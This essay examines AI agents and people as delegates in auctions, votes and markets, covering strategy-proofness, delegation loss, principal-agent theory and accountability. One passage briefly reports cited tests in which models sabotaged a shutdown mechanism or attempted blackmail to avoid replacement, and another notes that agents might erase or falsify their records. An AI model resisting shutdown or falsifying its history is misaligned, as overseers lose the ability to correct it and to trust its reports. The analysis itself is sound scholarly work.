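# Human Decision-Makers and Autonomous Agents as Participants in Coordinating Systems

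## What people and agents feed into a coordinating system

A coordinating system is any procedure that takes choices from several participants and produces a joint outcome. Whatever a participant submits is an input. The inputs are offers to buy and sell in a market, bids in an auction, votes in an election, and families' rankings of schools in a school-admission scheme. A team that settles on a plan is also a coordinating system, because each member's action or proposal shapes what the group does.

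A human decision-maker is a person who chooses the input themselves. An autonomous agent is software that chooses inputs without a person approving each one, usually on behalf of a person or organisation called the principal. A delegate is anyone or anything that decides on the principal's behalf, such as an employee or a program. The mandate is the set of instructions and limits that the principal gives the delegate.

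*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving software agents verifiable identities, includes an example that uses these terms together. Alice lets a program trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. Alice is the principal, the program is her delegate, and the dollar limit and time window make up the mandate. The permission expires when the window closes, and Alice can revoke it sooner if the program misbehaves.

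Mandates vary in form. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for access-control software, allows delegation that is unconstrained, limited to certain actions, valid only under stated conditions, or authorised jointly by several principals. Many real mandates are loose. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite the instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. A user who gives such an instruction hands over both the task and much of the authority to decide how to carry it out (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026).

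### One word for people, programs and thermostats

Economists call any decision-maker in a model an agent, whether it is a household, a firm or a central bank. In principal-agent theory, the word means someone who acts for somebody else. Computer scientists inherited both senses. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared the definitions then in use and traced them to two everyday meanings: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission.

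Franklin and Graesser defined the broader use of the term. They describe an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses the environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, since it runs once and its output does not normally change its later input. A school teacher qualifies, and so does a thermostat, which they accepted as the low end of a scale with humans at the top. They conceded that the class was probably too large to be useful without further requirements. For coordinating systems, the definition would also need to specify for whom the agent acts.

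In its notation, economic theory also treats the holder of private information and the chooser of a strategy as one agent. In the textbook model that *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reviews, an agent has private information, called its type θ, and chooses a strategy s. The mechanism, a set of formal rules that map inputs to an outcome, returns g(s). The designer has a target outcome f(θ) for each type, and the mechanism implements that target if the agent's best strategy s* gives g(s*) = f(θ).

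A delegate adds a step between the principal and the mechanism. The principal holds θ and issues a mandate m. The delegate then chooses s based on m and z, where z is everything else that influences its choice, such as its training or the text of a web page. The mechanism still processes only s, but s now reflects θ only as far as m or z carries information about θ.

Theorists can model a human and an AI agent separately. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, give each a different payoff function and treat the agent's preferences and abilities as unknown to the designer. They also defend analysing participants only through their preferences, beliefs and incentives, arguing that an auctioneer can raise revenue without knowing how a human brain produces a choice.

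Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the traditional design in AI research as a cycle in which a computer agent acts, observes the change, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next. This design treated other participants, including people, as just part of the environment. It was inadequate for what they call mixed-agent groups, in which computer agents and people work or compete together. Designers had to represent the beliefs of other participants and build separate models of how people decide, because people often do not maximise utility in the way standard models assume. In the negotiation experiments that Gal and Grosz report, traits such as altruism and selfishness affected which offers people accepted, and computer agents that accounted for those traits did better than agents playing the game-theoretic equilibrium. A model of another agent can therefore go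 wrong if it leaves out what kind of participant that agent is.

### Three roles behind one input

An input to a coordinating system involves three roles. Someone holds the preference it expresses, someone or something chooses it, and someone answers for it afterwards by paying the bill, explaining the choice or bearing a penalty. A woman who bids at an auction on a chair for her own kitchen fills all three roles, and the auctioneer has no reason to distinguish between them.

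The documentation of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical specification for purchases by software agents, starts from the observation that payment systems assume a human clicks "buy". Without that human, a merchant faces three questions: whether the user authorized the agent to make this purchase, whether the request reflects what the user wants, and who is accountable if the transaction is wrong. These questions correspond closely to the three roles.

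Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that human institutions bundle such roles because people come bundled. A service contract joins a lasting identity, a skill, a duty to perform, control of the work, liability and a claim to payment, all in one provider. Engineers can assign these separately. To show it, Gurney and Morstatter ran a simulation with sixteen providers of route planning, sixteen exact copies of their planning software, eight customers and sixty-four tasks, under three sets of rules:

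- Each copy enters the market as a new supplier, which owns its skill, owes the work and collects the pay.
- The original provider licenses the copy and collects the pay, while a temporary program with no account does the work and then disappears.
- Each copy becomes a successor of the original provider, the two share the duty to perform, and whichever does the work collects the pay.

The planned routes, completion times and results were identical in all three runs, and only the ownership, duties and payments differed. An observer could not have told from the technical record alone who owed the work or who earned the money. The simulation shows only that this separation is coherent. Every task succeeded, so no participant had to answer for a failure, and the model does not include incentives or efficiency.

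### A bid of 80 from three sources

Take a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule no bidder can gain by misreporting what the item is worth to her, a property that economists call strategy-proofness. The auctioneer opens an envelope and finds a bid of 80. It could have come about in any of these ways:

| How the bid of 80 arose | Whose preference | Who chose the number | Who answers |
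|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who values the item at 80 enters it | Hers | She did, now | She does |
| A fixed script she wrote enters it | Hers, as of the day she wrote it | She did, earlier | She does |
| A language-model agent enters it after she tells it to "get a good deal" | Hers in part, through a vague instruction | The agent | She does as account holder; the agent's developer or operator may share the blame |

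If she typed the number herself, the auctioneer may infer that the item is worth 80 to her, but this holds only if she understood the rule and made no mistake. If the next-highest bid is 65, she pays 65 and comes out 15 ahead.

Now suppose that a month ago she wrote a script that bids 80 on any listing of this model. She still chose the number, so the auctioneer may infer that an item of this description was worth 80 to her when she wrote the script. The auctioneer cannot tell from the bid whether it is still worth that to her, or whether she knows about the scratch on this particular one. The script makes no choices and is better thought of as her tool. By Franklin and Graesser's test, it resembles the payroll program. A script that tracked a live auction and revised its bid as the price moved would be much closer to an agent, and its bid would depend on her rivals' behaviour as well as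 her wishes.

The language-model agent is the hard case. A good deal depends on the gap between what the item is worth to her and what it costs, and her instruction states neither. The agent may have looked up past prices and decided that 80 was a bargain, or guessed her valuation from earlier messages. It may also have bid below its guess, which makes sense in auctions where winners pay their own bid but not in this one, where the winner pays the best rival bid. If the item is worth 120 to her and the best rival bid is 90, the agent's bid of 80 loses and she misses a gain of 30. If it is worth 60 to her and the best rival bid is 70, the agent wins and leaves her 10 worse off.

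When an agent bids 80, the auctioneer may infer that this agent, with this instruction and this information, produced that bid and, if the registration is in order, that an account holder stands behind it. To infer a valuation of 80, the auctioneer needs separate evidence on how such agents turn instructions into bids. This matters when the auctioneer uses bids for more than picking a winner, such as setting the minimum price for the next sale or claiming that the item went to the person who wanted it most.

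Hadfield and Koh describe the same gap for whole markets. An AI agent that shops as a "proxy consumer" may buy the wrong bundle of goods, and if enough agents do so, prices stop reflecting what people want.

### Where people and software may differ

The example matters more if software delegates behave differently from the people they replace. There are several reasons to suspect that they do, and each can be tested.

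People and agents get their preferences from different sources. A person's valuation comes from her needs, tastes and experience. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on human evaluators' scores or written principles. Bergemann and colleagues write that "AI preferences" can refer literally to the rewards from training, which are complex and opaque, or figuratively to whatever coherent pattern the agent's choices show. On either reading, they add, the agent's preferences depend on its instructions in most settings.

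Wording matters because the same woman, with the same valuation, might tell her agent "Get a good deal" or "don't lose this one" and get different bids. The agent's operator may also have added hidden instructions. People respond to wording too, so the difference between them and agents is one of degree, which is worth measuring. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose consistently, as textbook economic agents would, and newer work that disputes whether their preferences are stable. They judged the evidence too thin for economists simply to relabel AI systems as economic agents.

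Copies of one agent can share an error, which averaging across them does not reduce. Suppose that 1,000 bidders each misjudge an item independently, with a standard deviation of 10. The average of their errors has a standard deviation of about 0.3 (10 divided by the square root of 1,000). If all 1,000 use copies of one agent that makes one shared error, the standard deviation stays at 10. For prices to survive the mistakes of AI shoppers, Hadfield and Koh accordingly require that the errors be independent and average zero, and that the market be large. Copying may also concentrate a market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) raises the possibility that one agent with a strong reputation could take most of the work in its field, which no single human worker has the hours to do.

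The same work lists speed among the main differences between people and agents, and predicts that cycles of hiring and unemployment, which take years among people, will run much faster among agents. Hadfield and Koh present the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of correlated mistakes. US markets lost about $1 trillion in some fifteen minutes, and automated trading probably made the crash worse. But the study they rely on found that automated traders had too little capacity to bear risk and could not absorb the selling, so the episode is weak evidence about copying itself.

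Software may also follow instructions more readily than people do. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They write that in current AI systems this zone covers nearly everything that does not trigger a safety filter, so a misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents unquestioned. However, Hadfield and Koh mention tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism or attempted blackmail to avoid replacement. Obeying everyday requests and obeying a shutdown order may well be separate traits.

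People and agents also differ in how they can be punished. A person who defaults on a bid can lose money, reputation or a job, and that prospect influences how she acts beforehand. A program has no assets for a court to seize unless the law provides for them, and Hadfield and Koh warn that without reliable records an agent might erase or falsify its history. Penalizing the principal may work instead, provided she can control the agent. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when no person can fairly be held responsible.

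### People who act for others, and agents that ask first

People have long acted for others, as when employees bid for their firms, proxies vote for absent shareholders, and trustees invest for beneficiaries. If the woman sends an assistant to the auction and tells him to get a good deal, his bid of 80 is as hard to interpret as the language model's. Economists have studied delegates with their own motives for decades. They call this the principal–agent problem, and Tomašev and colleagues apply much of that work to AI.

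The objection is correct about preferences. People chose on behalf of others long before software existed, and a trustee is both a human decision-maker and a delegate. The assistant still differs from the program because he is one person with one reputation, cannot be run as a thousand copies, and can lose his job. An experiment that compares a person's own bid with her AI agent's bid therefore changes two things at once, since it introduces a delegate and makes the delegate a machine. To isolate the effect of the machine, the experimenter needs a human delegate with the same mandate for comparison.

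In other cases the agent proposes an input and a person approves it. Such software does not meet the definition of an autonomous agent, at least for the inputs the person reviews. Still, the choice is not wholly hers, because the agent picked the option and may have discarded others she never saw. If she knows the auction's rules and reads a proposed bid of 80 before approving it, the auctioneer may infer that the item is worth at least 80 to her, though it could be worth 120. If she approves the bid without reading it, her approval does not establish a minimum value.

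Payment systems have begun to record whether the user is present for a purchase. PayPal's guide to AP2 describes a cart mandate for when the user is present, in which the merchant signs the contents of the cart and the user signs to approve them, and an intent mandate for when the user is absent. The current AP2 specification has a checkout mandate for what the user is buying and a payment mandate for the payment. Both can serve as evidence in a dispute.

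eBay, which runs auctions as well as fixed-price sales, has written human review into its terms. The user agreement in force from 20 February 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*, forbids "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review" unless eBay permits it. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old clause next to the new one, and the old clause already banned robots and other automated means of access without permission. Since that general ban remains, an agent that waits for its user's approval may still need eBay's consent.

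## Theory of preferences: when the report belongs to someone else

The effect of adding a delegate is easy to see in a second-price auction, because theorists can prove which bid is best without knowing anything about the rivals. Suppose a bidder values an item at v and the highest rival bid is c. If she bids more than c, she wins, pays c and gains v − c. If she bids less, she loses and gains nothing. Her bid determines whether she wins, but it doesn't affect the price she pays if she does.

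Leaving ties aside, there are two cases. When c is below v, winning is worth v − c to her, and a bid of v wins. When c is above v, the item would cost more than it is worth to her, and a bid of v loses. Bidding v gives the better result either way, so she has no reason to guess what the others will do. With a value of 100, her gains are:

| Highest rival bid | Gain if she bids 80 | Gain if she bids 100 | Gain if she bids 120 |
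|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the general condition for a strategy-proof mechanism. For each participant it requires

u(F(θ, t), θ) ≥ u(F(θ′, t), θ),

where θ is her true private information, θ′ is any false version of it, t stands for whatever the others submit, and F maps the inputs to an outcome. Vickrey published the auction in 1961, and by 1973 Clarke and Groves had extended the idea to choices among many goods and public projects. The resulting Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total stated value and charges each participant for the loss that her presence causes the others. Its guarantee does not extend to every coordinating system. As *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out, no reasonable voting rule over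 three or more alternatives is strategy-proof in general unless one participant dictates the result.

The condition identifies the best input, but only experiments can show what people and models actually submit. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* found that truthfulness varied between language models. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that LLM agents came closer to the designer's intended result under strategy-proof rules.

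### The loss from delegation

The private information θ appears twice on the left side of Novikov's condition, once as the input and once in the utility used to evaluate the outcome. When a principal uses a delegate, the delegate supplies the input, but the utility is still the principal's. If she values the item at 100 and the best rival bid is 90, she wins and gains 10 by bidding truthfully. If her delegate bids 80, she loses the auction and gains nothing.

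The loss from delegation is the principal's utility under her own best input minus her utility under the delegate's:

L = u(s*, θ) − u(d, θ),

where s* is her best input, d is the delegate's, and everyone else's inputs stay the same. Here L = 10 − 0 = 10. Had the best rival bid been 70, L would have been zero, since a bid of 80 also wins and the price is the same. One auction may therefore give no sign of a delegate's error.

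The expected loss is more informative. Suppose the best rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200. Shading to 80 hurts her only if the rival bid lands between 80 and 100, which happens one time in ten and costs her 10 on average, so her expected loss is 1. Shading to 90 has an expected loss of 0.25, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Overbidding by the same amount has the same expected loss.

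This loss is different from poor fidelity. If she habitually shades her bids to 80, an agent that copies the habit has perfect fidelity but still costs her 10 when the rival bids 90. An agent that ignored the habit and bid 100 would have low fidelity but cause no loss.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates two causes of such losses. An agent that bids 80 because it cares more about saving money than about getting the item has an alignment problem, since its preferences differ from hers. An agent that shares her preferences but mistakes the auction for one where winners pay their own bid has a capability problem. The paper measures capability by how close the agent comes to the best payoff available, judged by the agent's own preferences. A clearer mandate might fix misalignment, but an agent that misunderstands the auction rule needs better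 training or an explanation of the rule.

### Whether honesty toward a delegate pays

Now suppose the delegate always bids 80% of the value the principal states. If she truthfully states 100, it bids 80 and loses to the rival's 90. If she states 125, it bids 100 and wins. The auction is still strategy-proof, so bidding her true value is still optimal, but she no longer chooses the bid directly and has to overstate her value to make the delegate bid 100.

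Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves a general version of this result. Let the delegate's reach be the set of inputs that some description of her preferences would lead it to submit. The most she can gain by misdescribing herself is

W = (her utility under the best input within reach) − (her utility under the input that an honest description produces).

Dube calls W within-range regret. A person's description to her delegate affects her only through the input it triggers, so choosing the best description amounts to choosing the best input she can trigger. Honesty toward the delegate is therefore optimal exactly when W is zero.

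W is the part of the loss L that she can recover by changing her description, so it can be smaller than L. If the delegate bids 80 whatever she tells it, W is zero, but L is still 10 against a rival bid of 90.

Whether a person should tell her agent her true value also depends on the auction format. In the second-price auction, she has no reason to lie to an agent that bids the value she states. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, the same agent earns her nothing if she tells it the truth. If it wins at 100, she pays 100 for an item worth 100 to her, so she does better by understating her value.

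Limits that developers or platforms place on agents can give principals a reason to misreport their preferences where none existed. Dube considers a first-price auction in which the best bid is half the principal's value and a cap holds the agent's bid to 40% of the stated value. A principal who values the item at 100 wants to bid 50, but if she reports 100, the agent bids only 40. If she reports 125, it bids 50. Dube proves that honesty is no longer optimal whenever such a limit moves the honest principal's bid away from her best one but leaves that best bid attainable, because some dishonest report must then produce it.

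It also matters when the limit on bids is applied. If an agent looks for the best bid among those allowed, an honest description remains optimal, although the best bid overall may not be allowed. But a filter that changes the bid after the agent has chosen it can reward a false description. Dube extends this argument to language models' safety training, which would then give users a reason to reword honest requests, but this extension is an interpretation. Dube found the predicted incentive in all 25 commercial models tested, but the tests used a bid cap added from outside, so the result does not measure any model's own safety training.

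The theorem treats the delegate as a fixed rule that converts descriptions into inputs. If a provider updates the model, both the rule and the description that serves the principal best may change.

### What principals tell their representatives

Dube's principals can describe themselves in full, and the model doesn't count the time and privacy that people give up when they explain their preferences. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) includes both in a game between two people who each send an AI representative to a joint decision.

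Each person has a preferred point θ on a line, such as how lively a weekend outing should be. The representative starts from a general assumption about what people want, μ. If its principal reveals a share α of her information, the position it is expected to take is

λ(α)θ + (1 − λ(α))μ,

where the weight λ rises with α. The team adopts the average of the two positions. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that decision and her preferred point, plus the cost of communicating.

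Chen and colleagues set λ(α) = α and the communication cost to −ln(1 − α) in their simulations. If μ is 0 and Alice and Bob both want 3, setting the derivative of each person's loss to zero gives 9(1 − α)² = 1, so each reveals two-thirds. The team ends up at 2, although both wanted 3, because each relies partly on the other to do the explaining.

If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants −3, the condition becomes 9(1 − α) = 1, and each reveals eight-ninths. The decision is 0, the same as if they had taken part in person. It would also have been 0 had both stayed silent, so their effort gains them nothing, but either would do worse by stopping while the other continued.

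A person with moderate views can benefit from a poorly informed representative on the other side. Suppose Alice wants 3 and Bob wants 1. In person they would settle on 2. With representatives, Alice reveals about 81% of her information, Bob reveals nothing, and the decision is roughly 1.2, much closer to what Bob wants.

Chen and colleagues prove that the two people's combined preference loss is never lower with representatives than with direct participation, so representatives are worthwhile only if they save enough effort. When both people want 3, each has a total loss of about 2.1, so they should send representatives only if the effort of taking part in person would be greater than 2.1 for each of them.

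One of the main results, that nobody reveals everything, follows almost directly from the assumption that full disclosure has an infinite cost. The comparison between allies and opponents is more informative, though it comes from a model with two people and one dimension of preference. Members in the model can withhold information but cannot lie, so it does not cover the misreporting that Dube studies.

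In a coordinating system, the assumed preference μ creates false agreement. If two people tell their representatives very little, their inputs will be similar even if their wishes differ, because both will be close to the same default.

### What the delegate knows and the principal does not

A delegate can also withhold information from its principal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economic theory of delegation to systems in which a supervising agent divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. The supervisor is the principal, whether it is a person or a language model. The theory's two main ingredients are information asymmetry, meaning that the delegate knows things the principal cannot easily observe, and differing goals. Together they produce agency loss, the gap between the outcome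 the principal intended and the actual outcome. The loss L above applies that idea to a single input.

Economists distinguish hidden information from hidden action. A used-car seller who knows the car is faulty has hidden information before the sale. An employee who slacks off unobserved takes a hidden action after being hired. Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a mine that yields $2,000 if the worker finds gold and $500 otherwise. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one-third to two-thirds, but the employer cannot see how hard the worker tries.

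On a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to make the effort, and the mine yields $1,000 on average before wages. With a $100 bonus for finding gold, working hard raises his expected pay by about $33, so he will work hard if that more than compensates him for the effort. The average yield then rises to $1,500, and the employer keeps about $1,433 of it after the expected bonus.

In the auction, the principal learns that her agent bid 80 and lost, but not whether it studied past prices or guessed. Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why this is hard to find out. Each agent works from a limited body of text that the others may never see, nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its internal parameters, and a model's later explanation may not match how it reached the decision. A principal could try to inspect every step, but that might take longer than doing the task herself.

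The case for performance pay carries over to software less securely than the analysis of hidden information. Critics object that models may not be the rational maximisers that the theory assumes. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train models to optimise explicit objectives, so the assumption suits them better than it suits people. But an objective used in training is not the same as a reward that a finished agent pursues. The miner works harder because he can spend the bonus, whereas an agent with fixed parameters receives a promised bonus only as another sentence in its instructions, and may or may not respond to it. Rauba and colleagues also concede that it is unclear what counts as a contract with a language model.

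### Reading preferences from choices

Researchers often work in the opposite direction and infer preferences from choices. Since people make mistakes, a standard approach is the noisy-choice model, which gives the probability of choosing option a as

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b. U is the chooser's utility, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If one of two options is better by 1 unit of utility, she picks it about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3.

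Analysts apply the formula in reverse to infer utilities from choices. If a shopper picks tea over coffee 73 times out of 100, then β times the utility difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. The choices alone do not separate the two factors, because a difference of 1 at β = 1 fits as well as a difference of one-third at β = 3. The analyst has to fix β by assumption or find further evidence.

An agent adds terms that the formula leaves out. Suppose a woman prefers kettle A to kettle B by 1 unit, but the company operating her shopping agent has added a hidden instruction that favours B by 2 units. The agent chooses as if she preferred B by 1 unit. At β = 3, it buys B about 95% of the time, so an analyst who treats the purchases as her own choices wrongly concludes that she prefers B, and becomes more confident of this with more data.

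In general, the agent's choices follow U(a) + k(a), where k is the combined effect of the mandate, its wording and the model's training. Purchases reveal only the sum. To separate the two terms, a researcher could change the instructions while the principal's wishes stay the same, or ask the principal directly.

Noise in an agent's choices also may not show how strongly its principal prefers one option. A person who wavers between two options probably has no strong preference between them. But when Dube repeatedly put the same requests to five reasoning models, each gave the same bid every time. Under the noisy-choice model, such consistency would imply a large difference in utility, even if the principal hardly cared.

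A natural reply is that context shapes human preferences too. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. When the wording described lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain rather than gamble. When it described deaths, only 22% of another group chose the same certain outcome, now worded as 400 people dying. The noisy-choice formula with β = 1 converts these percentages into a preference of about 0.9 units for certainty in the first group and about 1.3 units for the gamble in the second. Psychologists such as Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded from experiments on choice that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than recall one they already hold.

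In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and co-authors take the argument further, arguing that preferences cannot capture everything people value and that a utility function may misrepresent values that people cannot put on a common scale. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

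These arguments rule out a simple contrast between people with fixed preferences and agents without them. They also mean that the loss L can depend on how the item is described. Suppose the woman would value the item at 100 under one description and 85 under another. If her delegate bids 80 and is beaten by a rival's bid of 90, she loses 10 by the first valuation and nothing by the second. L is then a range from 0 to 10, and anyone who picks a single value from it must justify the choice.

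But a description sways the woman herself, who will own the kettle and may reconsider once she sees it described differently. A hidden instruction can sway her agent without changing her own wishes, and she may never learn of it. Role standards could help by forbidding an assistant to favour its operator's products without telling her, but they do not supply the number that an auction requires.

### Whether prompts break the VCG mechanism

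Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the VCG mechanism fails for language-model agents because their preferences depend on context, specifically the prompt, the text that instructs them. Its theorem holds that there is always some assignment of prompts under which truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy for at least one agent.

The proof starts with an agent that prefers outcome a to outcome b under one prompt and b to a under another. The agent receives the first prompt but submits the valuation it would have under the second, which changes the outcome from a to b. Guo calculates that the agent's payment can fall by more than the value it loses, so the agent can gain by submitting a false valuation.

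That calculation depends on an unusual payment formula. VCG normally charges an agent the value that others would get in its absence minus the value they get in its presence. Guo subtracts in the opposite order. In the auction with a rival bid of 90, the rival would get 90 if the woman stayed away and gets nothing if she wins, so the normal formula charges her 90. Guo's formula charges her −90, meaning she receives 90 along with the item. Someone who valued the item at 10 could then bid 1,000 and gain 100. People would therefore also have a reason to bid untruthfully, even with no prompts involved.

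With the normal formula, the agent's net gain equals the outcome's total value to all participants, including the agent's own true value, minus an amount that its input cannot affect. When the agent is truthful, VCG selects the outcome that maximises this total, so a false input cannot increase the agent's net gain. Guo's proof holds the first prompt fixed when it compares the two inputs, and the standard guarantee covers that situation. The proof therefore does not show that prompt-dependent preferences break VCG.

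Guo also qualifies the claim. The theorem shows only that a bad assignment of prompts exists, which may be improbable in practice, and it assumes that agents know their own valuations under the prompt they receive. If a prompt changes partway through a multi-round procedure, the standard guarantee may no longer apply, because it assumes that each participant's valuation is fixed.

A more basic problem remains even when the prompt is fixed, because VCG rewards an agent for truthfully reporting its own valuation, which may differ from the principal's. If the prompt "get a good deal" leads an agent to value the item at 80 when its principal values it at 100, the agent's truthful bid is 80. A rival who bids 90 then wins, and the principal misses a gain of 10.

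Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, in which the worst result of acting honestly at each step is at least as good as the best result of deviating, so a participant needs little foresight. In a rising-price auction, the usual example, a bidder stays in until the price reaches her value. Guo bounds the chance that a change of prompt reverses a decision by Tσ²/δ², where T is the number of decision points, σ is the size of the shift in valuation and δ is the smallest margin by which acting honestly beats deviating. With ten decision points and shifts one-twentieth the size of that margin, the bound is 2.5%. Such mechanisms may protect an agent that reasons poorly or wavers, but an agent that steadily values the item at 80 will still leave a rising-price auction at 80 and cost its principal the same 10.

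### Several agents in one system

Even perfect delegates can produce a poor joint result. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 to each and a seafront road worth 2. Congestion lowers the value to each car by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the seafront road. The motorway is better whatever the other car does, so both take it. If the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do, each passenger gets 3. If the cars had taken different routes, one passenger would have got 6 and the other 2, an average of 4.

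The loss L is zero for both passengers, because neither could do better by changing only her own car's route. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in other games of this kind the shortfall can be arbitrarily large, even when every agent is perfectly aligned and capable. Human drivers with the same payoffs would end up in the same jam. Making each car more faithful to its passenger does not solve the problem. The passengers would need a rule that coordinates the cars, perhaps with a payment to whoever takes the slower road.

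All of these models also assume that the number of participants is known. With two alternatives, majority voting is strategy-proof, since no voter can gain by voting against her own preference. Suppose two people vote for A and one votes for B. The B voter then enters two agents under other names, and they also vote for B. B now wins by 3 votes to 2, although no one's preference has changed and every ballot expresses its principal's true preference.

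Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara called this kind of manipulation false-name bidding in their work on internet auctions, and in 2004 they showed that VCG is vulnerable to it when several goods are for sale. Suppose a rival bids 100 for two items together and nothing for either alone, while a woman values the pair at 80. She loses if she bids truthfully under one name. If she enters as two bidders who each offer 90 for a different item, VCG awards her both items, because 180 exceeds 100. Each name pays the loss it causes the other bidders. The value they receive, measured by their bids, would be 100 without that name and is 90 with it, so the name pays 10. She obtains the pair for 20 and gains 60, while the rival, who valued the items more, gets nothing.

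People could always do this with false accounts or willing friends, but software makes the extra participants easy to create and run. Checking whether each agent faithfully represents its principal would not catch the fraud, because all three agents voting for B do. The organisers would have to count principals rather than agents, which requires evidence from outside the vote, such as proof that each entry represents a different person.

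## Theory of accountability: who answers for a joint decision

Evidence linking each entry to a person also helps when something goes wrong, because the organisers then know whom to ask. Suppose a woman values a chair at 80, her agent bids 800, and the best rival bid is 300. She wins and owes 300. She wants to know why the agent bid so much, the seller wants payment, and the auction house must decide whether to uphold the sale.

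Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can judge it and impose consequences. Scholars also define it in many other ways. Kaba counted 113 conceptions in a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations, which Cranefield and Oren (2026) cite in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, a viewpoint paper on software that gives and demands explanations. Cranefield and Oren find more agreement on the process, which Schillemans, a scholar of public administration, divides into phases: a party reports what it did, a forum questions the report, and the forum then reaches a judgment and may impose a sanction.

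### Which parts an agent can meet

An agent can explain a decision if it kept the right records at the time. Cranefield and Oren propose that it store the relevant facts for each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the results. If the log shows that the agent misread "80.0" as 800, the woman can see what went wrong. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards is weaker evidence than a log. But an agent that keeps such records for several people may expose one person's affairs when it explains what it did for another.

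Software can do some of the forum's work too. A program can compare each bid with the limit in the mandate and demand an explanation when the two conflict. It also needs a standard for deciding when to ask. In an example from Cranefield and Oren, a taxi driver estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes. A passenger who arrives after 25 minutes has no grounds for complaint, even if the trip could have taken 20. If the taxi reaches the airport 31 minutes late, she has grounds to ask why, but must weigh the time and effort of an inquiry against what she might gain. Compensation for an expensive missed flight could make it worthwhile. A program could make the same calculation, but its power to cancel a sale or fine a bidder would still come from the people who run the auction.

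Consequences are the hardest part of accountability to apply to an agent. After a failure, the forum can order someone to correct the error, compensate the victim, prevent a repeat or accept a punishment. An agent can correct an error and pay compensation from an account that someone else funds, and its operator can change its rules to prevent a repeat. Punishing an agent is harder, because punishment only works on a party that has something to lose and cares about losing it.

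### Whether an account without a sanction is only a report

Cranefield and Oren illustrate their proposal with a fictional earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route, meets an obstacle that is not on its map and arrives hours late. By then, the wounded people it was meant to supply are in much worse condition. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map. The robot replies that its rules allow such requests only when its map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum age to one hour for earthquakes and postpones drone maintenance so the drones can fly more mapping missions.

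A few days later, several drones stop working because of the missed maintenance. The operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician and makes doing so compulsory. Throughout the story, the robots answer questions and accept new rules, but none of them loses anything.

A critic can object that an agent that cannot be sanctioned merely reports, as a flight recorder does. Fox, a political scientist whose work Cranefield and Oren summarise, similarly distinguishes "soft" accountability, where an institution must answer questions, from "hard" accountability, where someone can also sanction it or make it compensate people.

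Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the accountability is for. If the purpose is to learn from a failure, the robot's answers were enough, because the operator's follow-up question, which a flight recorder could not have answered, exposed a bad rule. If the purpose is to deter careless work, the objection is much stronger. Cranefield and Oren expect rational agents to put more effort into tasks they may have to answer for, in order to avoid sanctions. A language model with fixed parameters may not have the goal of avoiding sanctions, just as it may not respond to the promise of a bonus.

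Financial penalties can provide some deterrence. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegate deposit a bond before it starts work and forfeit it if it loses a dispute. Suppose cutting corners saves 20 and the principal detects it one time in four. The expected penalty is a quarter of the bond, so the bond must exceed 80 for careful work to pay better. But the firm that funded the bond bears the loss, which gives it a reason to retrain or replace the agent. The bond therefore holds the firm accountable for the agent's conduct.

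### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with some machines the firm is not responsible either. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. The makers and operators of ordinary machines can do this. The maker specifies how the machine behaves, and the operator can rely on the manual.
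3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules for acting, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for harm that results from what it learned.

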